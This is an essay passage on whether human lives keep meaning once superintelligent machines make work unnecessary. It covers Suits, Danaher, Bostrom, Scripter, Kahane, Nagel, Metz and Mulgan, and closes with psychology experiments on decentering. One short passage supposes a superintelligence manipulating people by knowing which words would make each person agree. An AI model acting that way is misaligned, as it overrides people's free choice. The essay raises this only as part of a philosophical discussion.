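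*Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Christopher Yorke, 2018) critically examines Suits's proposal. The philosopher John Danaher sets out one of Yorke's arguments on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). Yorke argues that a utopia of games is unintelligible because we have no clear sense of what its games would involve, which we need particularly since we are supposed to start designing them now. Danaher remarks that "utopian game" is ambiguous. Where nobody needs to do anything, every activity is in a sense a voluntary struggle against unnecessary obstacles, so growing beans would count as a game as much as chess does.

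That broad sense of "game" weakens the objection, because we know what growing beans involves. It also weakens Suits's proposal, since saying that people will play games then means little more than that they will do things. Yorke's argument is stronger against the idea that somebody will invent games absorbing enough to fill a life that lasts for centuries, because nobody has described such a game.

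*Utopia and the meaning of life* (2019) defends Suits and concludes from his work that people today should look for challenges to overcome for their own sake. Some people may not be able to. One of Lederman's readers thought it was a sheltered view that most people could find real meaning without objectives beyond games. Lederman replied that academics like him often depend on their work more than other people do. Another reader, four years into retirement, said that he spent his time on films, books and video games, did not look for meaning, and was happy. His case shows that a person can be happy without being needed, but it doesn't show that games can make a life meaningful, because he doesn't claim that his life is.

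### Danaher's case for virtual worlds

Danaher welcomes the end of work. In Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), he calls the usual laments misplaced because many people do not enjoy their jobs, and he has since argued that paid work is "structurally bad", with rigid hierarchies and little freedom. But he thinks automation also threatens meaning outside work. Machines could take over moral and intellectual tasks too, and Danaher warns that people may end up passively receiving well-being and no longer changing anything themselves.

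People might merge with machines to keep up. Danaher discusses this option and its limitations at length in *Automation and utopia* (2019), but prefers a world in which people invent games and explore virtual realities. According to the review in Vector, a British science fiction magazine, he thinks such a world would secure human agency, stability, room for many different ideas of utopia, and a meaningful connection to the world outside.

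He rejects the sharp contrast between virtual and real, which makes "virtual" sound like "fake". He argues that much of what we call reality is virtual. A banknote, for instance, buys bread only because people treat it as money. He also argues that much of what we call virtual is real. Two people who become friends in an online game, for example, really are friends.

Danaher's virtual worlds differ from Nozick's experience machine, in which people only seem to do things. Players in a virtual world make real choices, can fail, and may compete against other people. The difference shrinks if players forget they are in a virtual world. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten imagines someone spending a century as Napoleon with little or no memory of any other life. He would believe that nations depended on him. Such a life might feel more purposeful than one spent playing chess, but it would depend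 on that false belief, which a chess player doesn't need.

### People for whom there is no substitute

Bostrom thinks relationships are among the things most likely to keep giving people purpose. Suppose a robot secretly replaced a mother and did everything better than she had, and the child never noticed. Bostrom thinks something of value would still be lost, because the child's relationship with that particular person would have ended, and people who care about truth in relationships would mind. Similarly, a child's drawing for its parents still has a point when a machine can draw better.

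He nevertheless argues that a superintelligence could build a "perfect parent substitute", and that parents who did the job themselves might be slightly harming their child. If a tired father will snap at his daughter and the robot will not, it may be selfish of him to put her to bed. Lederman is unsure. He suggests that these needs are small, and that the value of looking after one another could outweigh doing it slightly worse. That seems plausible for a bedtime story but much less so for a fever of 41 degrees. Parents could read the story themselves and leave the fever to the robot, as they already leave appendicitis to doctors.

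The argument from relationships is stronger for existing relationships than for future ones. No particular person is irreplaceable to a newborn baby, who does not yet know anybody. If a robot brought the child up from birth, the child's irreplaceable relationship might be with the robot. Parents who wanted that place in their child's life would have to start caring for the child early and keep doing enough of the work. Chace also raises the book's point that bringing up children would fill only a small part of a very long life, since twenty years is 2 per cent of a thousand.

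Some jobs might also remain because customers want a human to do them. Bostrom's examples are priests, prostitutes and politicians. If customers only want someone conscious, a conscious machine would do. A parishioner who wants to confess to a fellow sinner needs a human, though any human priest might serve. The demand also depends on taste, which might change in a generation that grew up with robot priests. But while the demand lasted, these workers would have what the doctor had lost, because someone would really need them to do the job.

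Promises and rituals can be even more personal. If a grandmother asked her descendants to remember her, a machine cannot do it for them, and nobody else can fast on Yom Kippur for someone who believes he ought to. Whether such duties give life a point when a god imposes them is a separate question. The reviewer suggests that politics would also still need people, since they would have to settle disputes such as whether to keep some mountains free of rescue machines. Their effort would be needed as long as they thought the decision should be their own.

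Lederman adds that no machine can take away the task of making oneself into a particular person, with one's own kind of patience, humour and taste. If human nature were malleable, a machine might design a better character than anyone could develop alone. But a person who accepted the design would have received their character from the machine, much as Peer could have had someone else choose his love of chair legs. People who wanted to develop their own character would have to refuse at least some of the help.

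### Scripter's argument that other sources do not cancel the loss

Even if there are things that could give life meaning, a given person may not be able to use them. Scripter makes this argument against those who say that people who lose their jobs need not worry, because there are other and perhaps better sources of meaning, such as families, hobbies and clubs. He accepts that these sources exist, and he accepts the economist Daniel Susskind's point that work matters to people largely because they live in a society built around it.

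Scripter replies that this dependence on circumstances also counts against the optimists. People who lose their jobs in the next few decades will do so in existing society, where a job brings respect and a way to contribute, and many unemployed people come to see themselves as failures. He cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who link the disappearance of working-class jobs in the United States to the loss of marriage and community, and to deaths of despair.

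His other reason concerns the people themselves. Scripter calls a theory of meaning "thick" if it holds that meaning comes from attachments that build up over a person's life. He draws on Bernard Williams's idea of "ground projects", which give someone a reason to go on living. Suppose that self-driving lorries replace drivers almost overnight. A man who has driven for thirty years and thinks of himself as a trucker has lost his place in the world. An excellent local choir is unlikely to make up for that, because he may have no training or interest in music. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem, and a basic income would not solve it, though it would replace the man's wages.

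He also names two kinds of damage he fears. A "meaning whack" is someone's sudden loss of a source of meaning, and a "meaning wipe" is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a trade. The lorry driver would suffer both, because he could not take his skills to another firm. The speed of change therefore matters. If the lorries took thirty years to arrive, a driver of thirty-five could keep his job until he retired, and young people could choose other work. If they took three years, every driver would have to start again. Scripter is sympathetic to slowing AI development for reasons like this.

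Scripter limits his conclusion to the transitional period, when many people still work, and does not claim that life would lack meaning in a society where people no longer worked. This is compatible with Bostrom's point that unemployment need not do the same harm where nobody has had a job for a long time. Scripter's argument therefore doesn't refute *Deep Utopia*, but it does show that people who live through the transition may be harmed in a way that their grandchildren's happiness does not make up for.

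Lederman compares the end of work to the changes in Val Camonica, an Italian valley where his wife's parents live. Its villages have their own dialects, with separate words for boiled chestnuts and chestnuts dried on a grate. Young people no longer speak these dialects, and that is a loss. But even the old people do not want to go back fifty years, when they could not be sure of a meal. Lederman expects to grieve for work in the same way, but he believes a world without it could be much better.

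The history behind people's attachments makes some losses impossible to repair, but it also gives reason for hope, because it makes some sources of meaning hard for a better machine to replace. The driver cannot exchange his trade for a choir because his life has grown around it. For the same reason, a father cannot exchange his daughter for a more agreeable child, and will not want to.

### Whether meaning needs work

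Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom overlooks an intrinsic connection between work and the meaning and values in human life. If work means paid employment, mothers and volunteers are counterexamples. The claim is more plausible if work means any sustained effort towards a goal, but then climbing mountains would count as work, and a solved world would have plenty of it.

The claim is most serious if work means effort that meets a real need. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a manager promises that robots will free everybody from the degradation of labour, and his engineer answers that there was "something good in service". The young Karl Marx went further, holding that people fully realise their nature by producing what others need. Lederman thinks these laments come from a certain upbringing. He recalls Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who gave up his job, cycled to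 Tibet and back, and wrote a 2021 post called "Lying Flat is Justice". Many overworked young Chinese admired the post, and they did not miss the dignity of toil. But factory work is a poor test of whether people find meaning in service, because a worker may never meet anyone the product helps. It would be better to consider nurses or village plumbers.

Astral Codex Ten offers the broader reassurance that most people have never transformed society and are just getting by, as they still could in Bostrom's utopia. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a meaningful life must leave a mark on history, but a weaker one to someone who wants to be needed on a smaller scale. A bus driver has not changed the world, but forty people would be late for work without her, and her brother relies on her to drive him to the hospital. In a post-instrumental world, none of them would need her to drive, though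 her brother might still want her to come with him.

Lederman says his deepest dread is of no longer feeling part of a joint human effort to gain knowledge, make art and improve the world. His contribution is minor and he cannot follow every detail of what the best people do, but he understands enough to feel that he belongs. He fears that in a future run by machines, he would not understand their work well enough to share in it. Games and friendships would not restore that feeling, nor would being useful if he could not tell what he was useful for.

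## Whether meaning needs a central place in the universe or a purpose set by a greater mind

Lederman fears losing the sense of belonging to something larger than himself. People have traditionally found that sense by believing that humans hold the highest place in the universe, or by serving a being higher than humans. *Intelligibility without meaning* observes that people used to be more confident their lives had meaning because of where they thought they stood in the cosmic scheme. A superintelligence would displace humans from the highest place, but it might be a higher being that people could serve.

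### Kahane on cosmic significance

Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, distinguishes a thing's significance from its value. On this account, a thing is significant if it has or brings about enough value to deserve attention given what else is in view. A stain on your suit is a small misfortune. If you then witness a terrible accident, the stain is as bad as before, but it no longer deserves your attention. After a week among wounded soldiers in the American Civil War, Walt Whitman wrote to his mother that nothing people call trouble seemed worth talking about. A thing is cosmically significant if it still deserves attention when everything is in view.

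Williams dismissed the idea of a cosmic standpoint because he thought the cosmos has no point of view. Kahane replies that the cosmic standpoint is that of anyone who tries to take everything into account, so the cosmos itself doesn't need a point of view. He adds that people already know how to start taking this wider view, because they can compare the importance of a stain with that of an accident.

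The size of the universe doesn't make us insignificant. The part we can observe contains about 300 sextillion stars but, as far as anyone knows, almost nothing of value, and it doesn't matter if a lifeless planet explodes. If life exists only on Earth, living things here are the only things anywhere that matter, and humans have the largest share of that importance if intelligence has special value, as most people believe. But if the universe is full of other civilisations, our share is small, and smaller still if their achievements far exceed ours. Kahane's argument is about aliens, but machines could have the same effect if they had value in themselves.

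Suppose that each human life has a value of 1, that there are 8 billion people, and that we ignore other animals.

| | Value of each human life | All human lives | All machine minds | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine minds | 1 | 8 billion | 0 | 100 per cent |
| Some machine minds | 1 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 50 per cent |
| Many greater machine minds | 1 | 8 billion | 792 billion | 1 per cent |

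An impartial observer who divided a hundred days according to value would give us all hundred at first, then fifty, then one, as our share of the total value fell. But no human life would have become worth less, and if all human beings died, the loss would be 8 billion lives in each case.

Kahane says that our existence would make little difference if others exist. That is true only as a matter of proportion. Whitman's remark is persuasive because ordinary troubles are already small. A mother whose daughter dies in a war that kills a million people would not agree that the death had become insignificant, and it is hard to see what mistake she would be making.

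He also thinks that being rare makes us more valuable, as an antique statue is more precious if few others like it survive. Machine minds could take away some of this extra value, and how much would depend on what we count as the same kind of thing. We would no longer be the only intelligent beings, but humans would be as rare as before.

Machines that felt nothing might have no value in themselves, in which case they would not reduce our share of the world's value. They could still be very significant because of their effects, for example if they decided which people lived and died. Humans would then still have most of the value in the world but no longer control what happened to it.

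A person who takes pride in belonging to the highest species has less to lose than the table suggests. Kahane points out that cosmic significance, if we have it, belongs to humanity as a whole. Each of us is already one among billions. In the example, one person's share of the total falls from one in 8 billion to one in 800 billion, and few people could have based their self-respect on even the larger share.

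Religious history also suggests that people can find life meaningful without being the highest beings. Medieval Christians believed that they ranked far below God and below the angels too. Being at the physical centre of the universe was no great honour either, since Dante put Satan there, at the centre of the Earth. Medieval Christians did not generally conclude from this that their lives were pointless. But they believed that God cared about them, and people could not assume that a superintelligence would.

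### Nagel on why no position in the universe would settle the matter

In his 1971 essay "The Absurd", Nagel considered the complaint that our lives are meaningless because nothing we do now will matter in a million years. If that is so, he answered, then nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our lives will not matter then. He also rejected the complaint that our lives are absurd because we are tiny. If they are absurd at our present size, he argued, they would be no less absurd if we filled the universe.

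Nagel thought that the feeling of absurdity comes from a conflict within ourselves. We take our lives seriously, but we can also step back and see that our reasons for doing so depend on standards that we cannot justify without relying on them. Learning that humans were the most important beings in the universe, or had a part in a magnificent plan, would not end this conflict, because we could still step back and ask why that was worth caring about.

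Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, notes that Kahane does not challenge Nagel's view that size is irrelevant. They disagree more about how things look from outside. Nagel wrote elsewhere that our death seems unimportant from that standpoint. Kahane objects that if we are alone, the death of our whole species might be the end of intelligent life, which would be important from any standpoint. He may be right, but this doesn't answer Nagel's doubt, which even the most important species could have.

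Nagel did not think the doubt should stop us from acting. In "The Absurd" he observed that nobody needs a further justification for taking aspirin for a headache or stopping a child from touching a hot stove. These reasons never depended on our being the greatest minds, so they would still hold if a superintelligence arrived.

### Purposes that somebody else sets

Some philosophers think that a human life has meaning, in the main sense of the word, only if someone made humans for a purpose. *Would our lives be more meaningful if the universe had a purpose* (Blog of the APA, 2024) gives the example of Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that human life has no such meaning because no God made us for a purpose, the way a knife-maker makes a knife for cutting.

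A superintelligence could not have made anyone alive today for a purpose, because we would have existed before it did. If anything, we would have made it for a purpose of ours. It could give us tasks only as an employer or a general does, by taking on people who already have lives of their own. People it later bred or designed would be more like a knife, which is made for a purpose.

The philosopher Kurt Baier argued in a 1957 lecture that assigning a person a purpose is degrading. In *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, Metz (2000) quotes his example. If you ask a man in livery at a garden party, "What is your purpose?", you insult him, because you speak as if he were a gadget or a slave. Nobody is offended if we say that a dog is or isn't a sheepdog, but people have purposes of their own. Baier concluded that a God who made us to serve a purpose would be treating us merely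 as a means to his ends. A perfectly good God would not do that, so he could not give our lives meaning in this way.

Baier's objection applies even if God is unselfish and the purpose does us no harm. A slave's owner might set him tasks that kept him healthy and cheerful, and the arrangement would still be degrading. Baier did not object to people being useful. A stranger has no reason to mind being asked what she does for a living, even though the question is about how she is useful.

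In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick imagines us learning that God created us as food for important space travellers. We would then have a purpose chosen by a greater being, and somebody who mattered would need us, but hardly anyone would feel that this had given their life a point. Nozick also imagines that our part in God's plan might be trivial, like mending a tap with a slightly annoying drip. That purpose would be harmless, but too small to organise a life around.

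Nagel had used a similar example in "The Absurd". If other creatures had bred humans for food, he wrote, our lives would be meaningful to them, but it is not clear how that would make our lives meaningful to us. We also wouldn't know whether the creatures' own lives had any significance. A person who hopes to gain meaning by serving a superintelligence faces the same two difficulties.

### Which purposes would respect us

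Metz thinks Baier was wrong to conclude that every purpose from God would degrade us. In *How God could assign us a purpose without disrespect* (Metz 2013), he distinguishes treating someone as a means from treating them merely as a means. A customer who pays a barber for a haircut treats him as a means, while one who forces him at gunpoint treats him merely as a means. God could similarly ask us to do something without threatening or tricking us, and we could refuse. For example, Metz suggests, God could ask us to use our free will to act morally. God could not force us to do that, since he would value our good choices only if we made them freely.

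A request can be exploitative when the person making it controls everything the other person needs. It is wrong, for example, to offer a starving woman food in return for a kidney. But Metz doubts that it would be wrong to offer her food in return for part-time work at a soup kitchen, because the work would not harm or degrade her. If a superintelligence ran the farms, hospitals and power stations, nearly everything it asked of people would resemble an offer to a starving person. Whether it treated them decently would depend mostly on what it asked for.

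We would also struggle to tell whether such a mind was asking us or manipulating us. A superintelligence might know which words would make each person agree. Someone who heard those words could not really have refused, even though the superintelligence had not threatened her or lied to her.

The philosopher Sagid Salles revived Baier's objection in 2010 by arguing that God would treat people badly whichever purposes he chose. If he gave everyone the same purpose, those born with the right talents would have an unfair advantage. If he gave each person a different purpose to suit their talents, he would restrict their choices, because someone meant to be a human rights lawyer would have a less meaningful life if they became a pianist instead.

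Metz offers three answers. First, meaning might depend on how much of their possible progress people make. Someone who made 90 per cent of the progress open to her would have a meaningful life, even if a more gifted person made more progress with less effort, while someone who made only 35 per cent would not. Second, God could give each person many suitable purposes to choose from, so that the future lawyer could instead become a philosopher or a union organiser. Third, if God made someone for one purpose, that purpose might be part of who she is, and complaining about it would be odd, like complaining about not being born in another century. Metz is unsure about this third answer, and a superintelligence could not use it with people who already existed, because they were who they were before it had any plans for them.

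Even if these answers succeed, they show only that God could give us a purpose without wronging us, not that the purpose would make our lives meaningful. For example, a superintelligence could politely ask us to fix a dripping tap, but that task would be too trivial to give our lives meaning.

Metz also doubts that God's purposes would be what makes life meaningful. He suggests that if only a relationship with God can make life meaningful, the best explanation is that God is perfect in ways that nothing else is, such as being outside time and having no parts. But a being outside time could hardly have purposes, so something else about God would have to be the source of meaning. If this is right, a superintelligence could not take God's place, because it would exist in time and have many parts.

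### Whether people must understand the purpose they serve

In the Book of Job, a good man loses his wealth, his ten children and his health. His friends tell him he must have sinned. Job demands an explanation, and God replies by asking where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth, and whether Job can catch the monster Leviathan with a hook. Job submits, though God has not told him why he suffered. The reader, however, knows that he suffered because God let Satan test whether Job was good only because he was rewarded for it.

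Many believers similarly accept that we do not know the divine plan in any detail, as Forrest (2017) mentions in *Review of Purpose in the Universe*. Metz argues that meaning could come from fulfilling God's purpose even if nobody knew what it was. He compares this with utilitarianism, which could be the correct moral theory even though it is extremely hard to know which action will have the best results.

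The comparison shows that our ignorance would not make the theory false, but it doesn't show that ignorant people can get meaning from God's purpose. As Metz explains, the theory requires people to fulfil the purpose, and most of its supporters add that they must do so by free choice. Someone who cannot say what a purpose is cannot freely pursue it, even if she can freely follow instructions.

People often find meaning in work they only partly understand. Many of the women who operated code-breaking machines at Bletchley Park during the Second World War did not know what the messages said or how the machines worked. But they knew the work was meant to help defeat Nazi Germany, and they wanted that too. If one of them had learned in 1950 that her machine had decoded only trivial messages, she would have felt that she had wasted those years, because her sense of purpose had depended on a false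 belief about what the work was for.

On the opposite view, a purpose that a person cannot grasp or endorse is only a use that someone makes of her. In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour without asking her. She died that year, but the cells kept multiplying and helped scientists test the polio vaccine. It would be strange to say that this great benefit to others gave her life a meaning it had lacked, because she never knew about it and never chose it. On Wolf's theory, it could not have given her life meaning, because a person must care about what she contributes to.

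Learning what a purpose is can make it harder to endorse. A soldier who finds out why his general wants to burn a village may be ashamed of his part in it, and Job might have found his losses harder to bear if he had known they were a test. People who asked a superintelligence to explain its purposes would run the same risk.

Of the five senses in which people can understand another mind's values, seeing the point again matters most. The women at Bletchley had a goal whose point they could see and share, even though they could not survey the whole war effort. If space travellers bred us for food, we could state their goal in one sentence, but that would not console us, because we could not see and share its point.

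Trust can partly make up for not understanding a task's purpose. Suppose a machine that has been curing a village's diseases for fifty years asks the villagers to keep a pond clear of weeds, and says it cannot explain why in terms they would follow. They might sensibly agree, and might even enjoy the work. But the meaning they found in it would probably come from things they do understand, such as gratitude or the thought that the pond had something to do with their children's health. If they discovered that the pond was there to cool a paperclip factory, they would feel used, although their work and its results had not changed.

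A purpose people cannot understand can get its meaning from one they can, as long as they have good reason to believe the two are connected. Religious believers think God's goodness gives them such a reason. With a machine, people could base that belief only on its past behaviour and whatever they could find out about how it worked.

### Mulgan's purpose without people

There may also be a cosmic purpose in which humans have no part. Mulgan defends this possibility in *Purpose in the Universe* (2015) and calls it ananthropocentric (not centred on humans) purposivism. He sets out the argument briefly in *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?*

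1. Believers argue that only a God can explain why there is something rather than nothing, and why the universe is friendly to life. If they are right, the universe has a purpose, but it doesn't follow that God is kind to us.
2. Atheists argue that a loving God would not have allowed so much suffering, or put us in one small corner of an enormous universe. If they are right, there is no God who loves us, but there might be one who takes no interest in us.
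3. So a universe with a purpose that has nothing to do with humans fits the best arguments on both sides.

The purpose need not belong to a person. Some philosophers, including John Leslie, hold that the universe exists simply because it is good that it should, and Mulgan leaves room for this view. Mulgan does not claim to have proved his own view. He thinks reasonable people can read the evidence in several ways, and that we should be especially wary of conclusions that flatter or comfort us. Believers can take comfort in thinking that we matter, and atheists in thinking that nothing does, but on his view something matters and it isn't us. The comfort a belief gives us is a good reason to re-examine it, but being unwelcome does not make a belief more likely to be true.

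Mulgan thinks humans are irrelevant partly because our minds are so limited. A review of *Purpose in the Universe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the same could be said of any finite being, since a greater one is always possible. If the objection is sound, a superintelligence that dismissed humans as too simple to figure in the cosmic purpose would have to question its own place in that purpose. The reviewer expects Mulgan to fall back on the argument from suffering, which more advanced creatures might be able to answer in their own case even if we cannot in ours.

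Forrest rejects the idea that God might care about superior beings but not about us. People ignore slugs because they have limited time and attention. A God who could attend to everything would have no such excuse, and should care about slugs in whatever way suits a slug. This reply works less well for a superintelligence, because its resources would be vast but finite, and caring for us would use some that it could put to other purposes.

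Mulgan's book includes a conversation between seven imaginary converts to his view. He thinks they would lose a great deal, including any hope that God loves them back, but would keep three things that an atheist lacks. They would have an extra reason to study the universe, since cosmology and philosophy might reveal its purpose. They could admire God, and perhaps worship him, without expecting anything in return, much as a woman can love Bach's music although Bach never heard of her. And if they learned something about the cosmic values, they could give more weight to human activities that resemble them. For example, if God made the universe because it contains complex things governed by simple mathematical laws, they would have a new reason to rank ordered, imaginative work above frivolous pleasures.

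These benefits depend on different amounts of understanding. Studying the universe requires only the belief that there is a purpose to find. People would have to see something good in that purpose to admire God for it, and they would also have to know what the cosmic values are to imitate them. A superintelligence might help, since Mulgan suggests in his essay for Oxford University Press that such machines could discover a cosmic purpose before we do. But if the machine could tell us only that a purpose exists, and not what it is, we would have the first benefit and little reason to hope for the others.

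Most of what people now live for would be unaffected. According to Forrest, Mulgan thinks that human well-being matters even though it has no cosmic significance, and that we ought to care about one another whether or not God cares about us. Forrest says Mulgan also thinks we overvalue individuals compared with the group.

Forrest adds a possibility that is easy to overlook in Mulgan's three-way choice between a loving God, an indifferent God and no God. God might have had no particular wish for humans to exist but come to love them once they did, just as parents can love an unplanned third child as much as the other two. Forrest thinks this kind of love involves a willingness to mend what is broken instead of replacing it, even when mending takes more effort. A superintelligence might care about people in this way and still have nothing for them to do.

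## What experiments show about losing a central place

Even if a philosopher shows that human lives would be worth just as much with humans ranked second, people might still feel that their lives mattered less. Whether they would is a question for history and psychology. A decentering is a change in knowledge or circumstances that removes humans from a central place they believed they held. Some writers think humanity has already lived through several, and psychologists have begun to test how people react when machines do things that only humans used to do.

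### Freud's three blows and a proposed fourth

In 1917 Sigmund Freud wrote that science had dealt three blows to human self-regard. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that people descend from animals. Freud's own theory, psychoanalysis, then showed that much of the mind works without our knowledge, so the ego is "not master in its own house". He thought this third blow was probably the most wounding.

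Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind present AI systems, add a fourth blow in *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution*. They argue that AI is removing humans from the top of the scale of intelligence, whether or not machines are conscious, because the change concerns what machines can do. They also expect people to feel it more directly than the earlier blows. It took study to see what Copernicus's theory implied, but anyone with a phone uses predictive text and automatic translation.

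Cambria and colleagues predict two defensive reactions. Some people will insist that AI is a tool with no real understanding, and others will imagine it as a rival about to take control. Either belief could be a defence against hurt pride, but a person could also reach either one by weighing the evidence, and the paper does not explain how to tell the difference. It argues from history and examples and does not measure how anyone feels. Freud's list and the paper's both end with an idea from the list-maker's own field, which is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

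Cambria and colleagues find some reassurance in the fact that societies eventually absorbed the ideas of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, despite initial resistance. They also think that human dignity need not depend on being the cleverest. They may be right about dignity regardless of this history, but the history is reassuring only if the earlier ideas really did distress people.

### Whether Copernicus hurt anybody's pride

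In *The great Copernican cliché*, Danielson (2001) argues that the first blow is largely a later invention. In Aristotle's physics, the centre of the universe was where heavy things ended up, not the place of honour that the usual story assumes, and the Earth was there because earth is the heaviest element. Medieval scholars therefore held the centre in low regard. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides taught that the nearer a thing is to the centre, the darker and more inert it is, and in the eleventh century al-Biruni called the centre the lowest part. Dante followed the same logic when he put Satan there. In 1568, 25 years after Copernicus published his theory, the French essayist Montaigne still described people as living "in the dirt and filth of the world".

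Singham (2007) points out in *The Copernican myths* that if the centre was the bottom, Copernicus raised the Earth's status by moving it closer to the heavens. Copernicus wrote that God had framed the system of the universe "for our sake". In a 1536 letter encouraging him, Nicholas Schönberg remarked that the new theory put the Sun in the lowest, and thus the central, place. Danielson speculates that Copernicus felt awkward about giving the Sun this low position, and described it as sitting on a royal throne partly to make up for it.

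According to Singham, Danielson finds that some writers described Copernicus's theory as a demotion from 1650 onwards, and the idea had taken hold completely by the late eighteenth century. Azaroff (2008) complained in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model* that Singham had left out facts that support the popular version.

Danielson's witnesses are also mostly scholars and poets, who can't tell us how a miller or a village priest felt. Maimonides warned his readers not to think that the spheres and the angels existed for our sake, so some people probably did think so. People could believe both that they lived at the bottom of the universe and that God had made it for them, so moving the Earth need not have disturbed the second belief, and Copernicus kept it. Cambria and colleagues cite the trial of Galileo in 1633 as an example of resistance to decentering,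 but Church authorities could object to a theory because it seemed to contradict the Bible, whether or not it hurt their pride.

If Danielson is right, people could take the moving Earth as an honour in 1550 and as a humiliation in 1800, so Copernicus is not an example of humanity recovering from a demotion. His case may instead show that how much a discovery hurts depends on what people say about it. Psychologists can test that by giving different people different accounts of the same discovery.

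### Death, Darwin and a passage by Carl Sagan

There is better evidence that Darwin's theory has distressed people. The biologist Richard Dawkins says a foreign publisher of his first book could not sleep for three nights after reading it. A teacher wrote to him that the book had left a pupil in tears because it persuaded her that life was empty and purposeless. Tracy, Hart and Martens (2011) quote these stories in *Death and Science* and ask whether a wish for meaning affects which theories people accept.

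The experiments compared evolution with intelligent design, the claim that living things are too complex to have arisen naturally and must have been made by an intelligent designer. Its supporters present it as science, though no scientific evidence supports it. The experiments were based on terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death could cause crippling anxiety, and that people control this anxiety by clinging to beliefs that make the world seem orderly and meaningful. If that is right, reminding people of death should make them more favourable to intelligent design, which gives human life a purpose, or less favourable to evolution, which does not appear to.

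In each of five studies, the researchers asked some participants to write about their own death and others to write about dental pain, which is unpleasant but not fatal. Participants then read a short passage by Dawkins defending evolution, one by the biochemist Michael Behe defending intelligent design, or both. They rated how intelligent and knowledgeable each writer was, whether they agreed with him, and how good his theory was.

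The table shows how writing about death changed these ratings. Each number is d, the gap between the two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers vary. When d is 0.40, a random person from the higher-scoring group will outscore a random person from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

| Study | Participants | Support for evolution | Support for intelligent design |
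|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 psychology students | No reliable change | Up (0.40) |
| 2 | 352 students from 179 universities | Down (0.24) | No reliable change |
| 3 | 832 American adults | Down (0.30) | No reliable change |
| 4, without Sagan | About half of 269 psychology students | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| 4, with Sagan | The other half | No reliable change | Down (0.64) |
| 5 | 99 students taking natural science courses | Up (0.33), borderline | Down (0.35), borderline |

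In Study 3 the passages were almost identical, except that one defended evolution under Dawkins's name and the other defended intelligent design under Behe's, so writing style could not explain the result. Religious participants liked intelligent design more to begin with, but thinking about death affected them about as much as everyone else.

Study 4 tested whether the effect would disappear if science itself seemed meaningful. After writing about death or dental pain, half the students read a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan. He argued that even if we are "merely matter", we can find a purpose by seeking to understand where life came from, though we have to work it out for ourselves. Among these students, those who had written about death supported intelligent design less than those who had written about dental pain. Sagan was a surprising choice for a reassuring passage, because he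 was also one of the best-known tellers of the Copernicus story, which he called the first of the "Great Demotions".

The students in Study 5 did not read Sagan, but they had already taken university science courses, typically about eleven. Tracy and colleagues expected them to find meaning in science without reading him, and the students reacted in the same direction as Sagan's readers. The researchers conclude that people faced with death look for a purpose, and no longer need intelligent design for this if they can find purpose in science. This would give some support to the idea that trying to understand the world can help make a life meaningful.

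The results are less consistent than that conclusion suggests. The predicted shift appears clearly only in the first three studies. Among the students in Study 4 who did not read Sagan, it was not statistically significant (p = 0.17, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur about 17 times in 100 if writing about death had no effect). It was significant among students who returned for a follow-up months later, but there were only about 26 people in that comparison. In Study 5, each of the two changes is significant only on a lenient test that ignores differences in the unexpected direction. The form of the shift also varied, with more support for design in one study and less support for evolution in two others. The researchers attribute this to the different kinds of participant, but measuring two attitudes also gives an experimenter two chances to find an effect.

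Study 4 had no group that read a neutral passage instead of Sagan's. We can't be sure that his message reversed the effect, but it is hard to see why two minutes of reading about something else would have done so.

Later work has cast doubt on the method. In 2022, the Many Labs 4 project reported that 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants in total, had tried to repeat a well-known 1994 experiment in which Americans who had been thinking about death became more favourable to a writer who praised the United States than to one who criticised it. The laboratories found no such effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. They did not ask about evolution, but Tracy and colleagues used the same kind of reminder of death, and their largest study had little more than half as many participants. Their findings need a new, larger test before anyone relies on them.

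Even if the findings hold up, they come from people thinking about death, not from people learning that humans are less special than they thought. The researchers asked participants for opinions about two theories, but did not ask whether their own lives felt meaningful. Sagan's passage may also depend on readers being able to think of themselves as members of the only species known to be working out how life began. If a superintelligent machine had already worked it out, a reader could still try to understand the answer, but she would be learning it from the machine and might find that less consoling.

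### Traits that people call essentially human

When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people often sounded defensive and steered the conversation towards what AI could not yet do. The two wondered whether people were changing their idea of what makes us human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested this.

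They listed 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using language, using logic, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, including having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having a personality. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Participants thought humans were better at everything on the list, but only slightly better at the shared attributes. The researchers then gave about 800 other people an article, which was about advances in AI for half of them and about the remarkable attributes of trees for the rest. Everyone rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human.

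Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect", and they found it again in further experiments, with nearly 5,000 participants in all. In one of these, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who read about AI did not rate the shared attributes, such as logic, as less essential.

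This looks like a mild response to a threat, but it could also be ordinary contrast. Someone who has just read about birds may mention fur when asked what is essential to being a bat, without feeling that birds have threatened bats. The ratings show what people emphasised after reading about AI, but not whether anyone was upset.

The change could still matter if it lasted, because a new machine can undermine any definition of humanity based on what machines lack. The data come from before ChatGPT made language models famous. Many users would now say that a chatbot has, at least on the surface, a sense of humour and a personality, which are both on the distinctive list. Santoro and Monin acknowledge that the list of shared attributes is growing. They ask whether people will keep finding new ways to set themselves apart or will get used to AI advances and stop trying.

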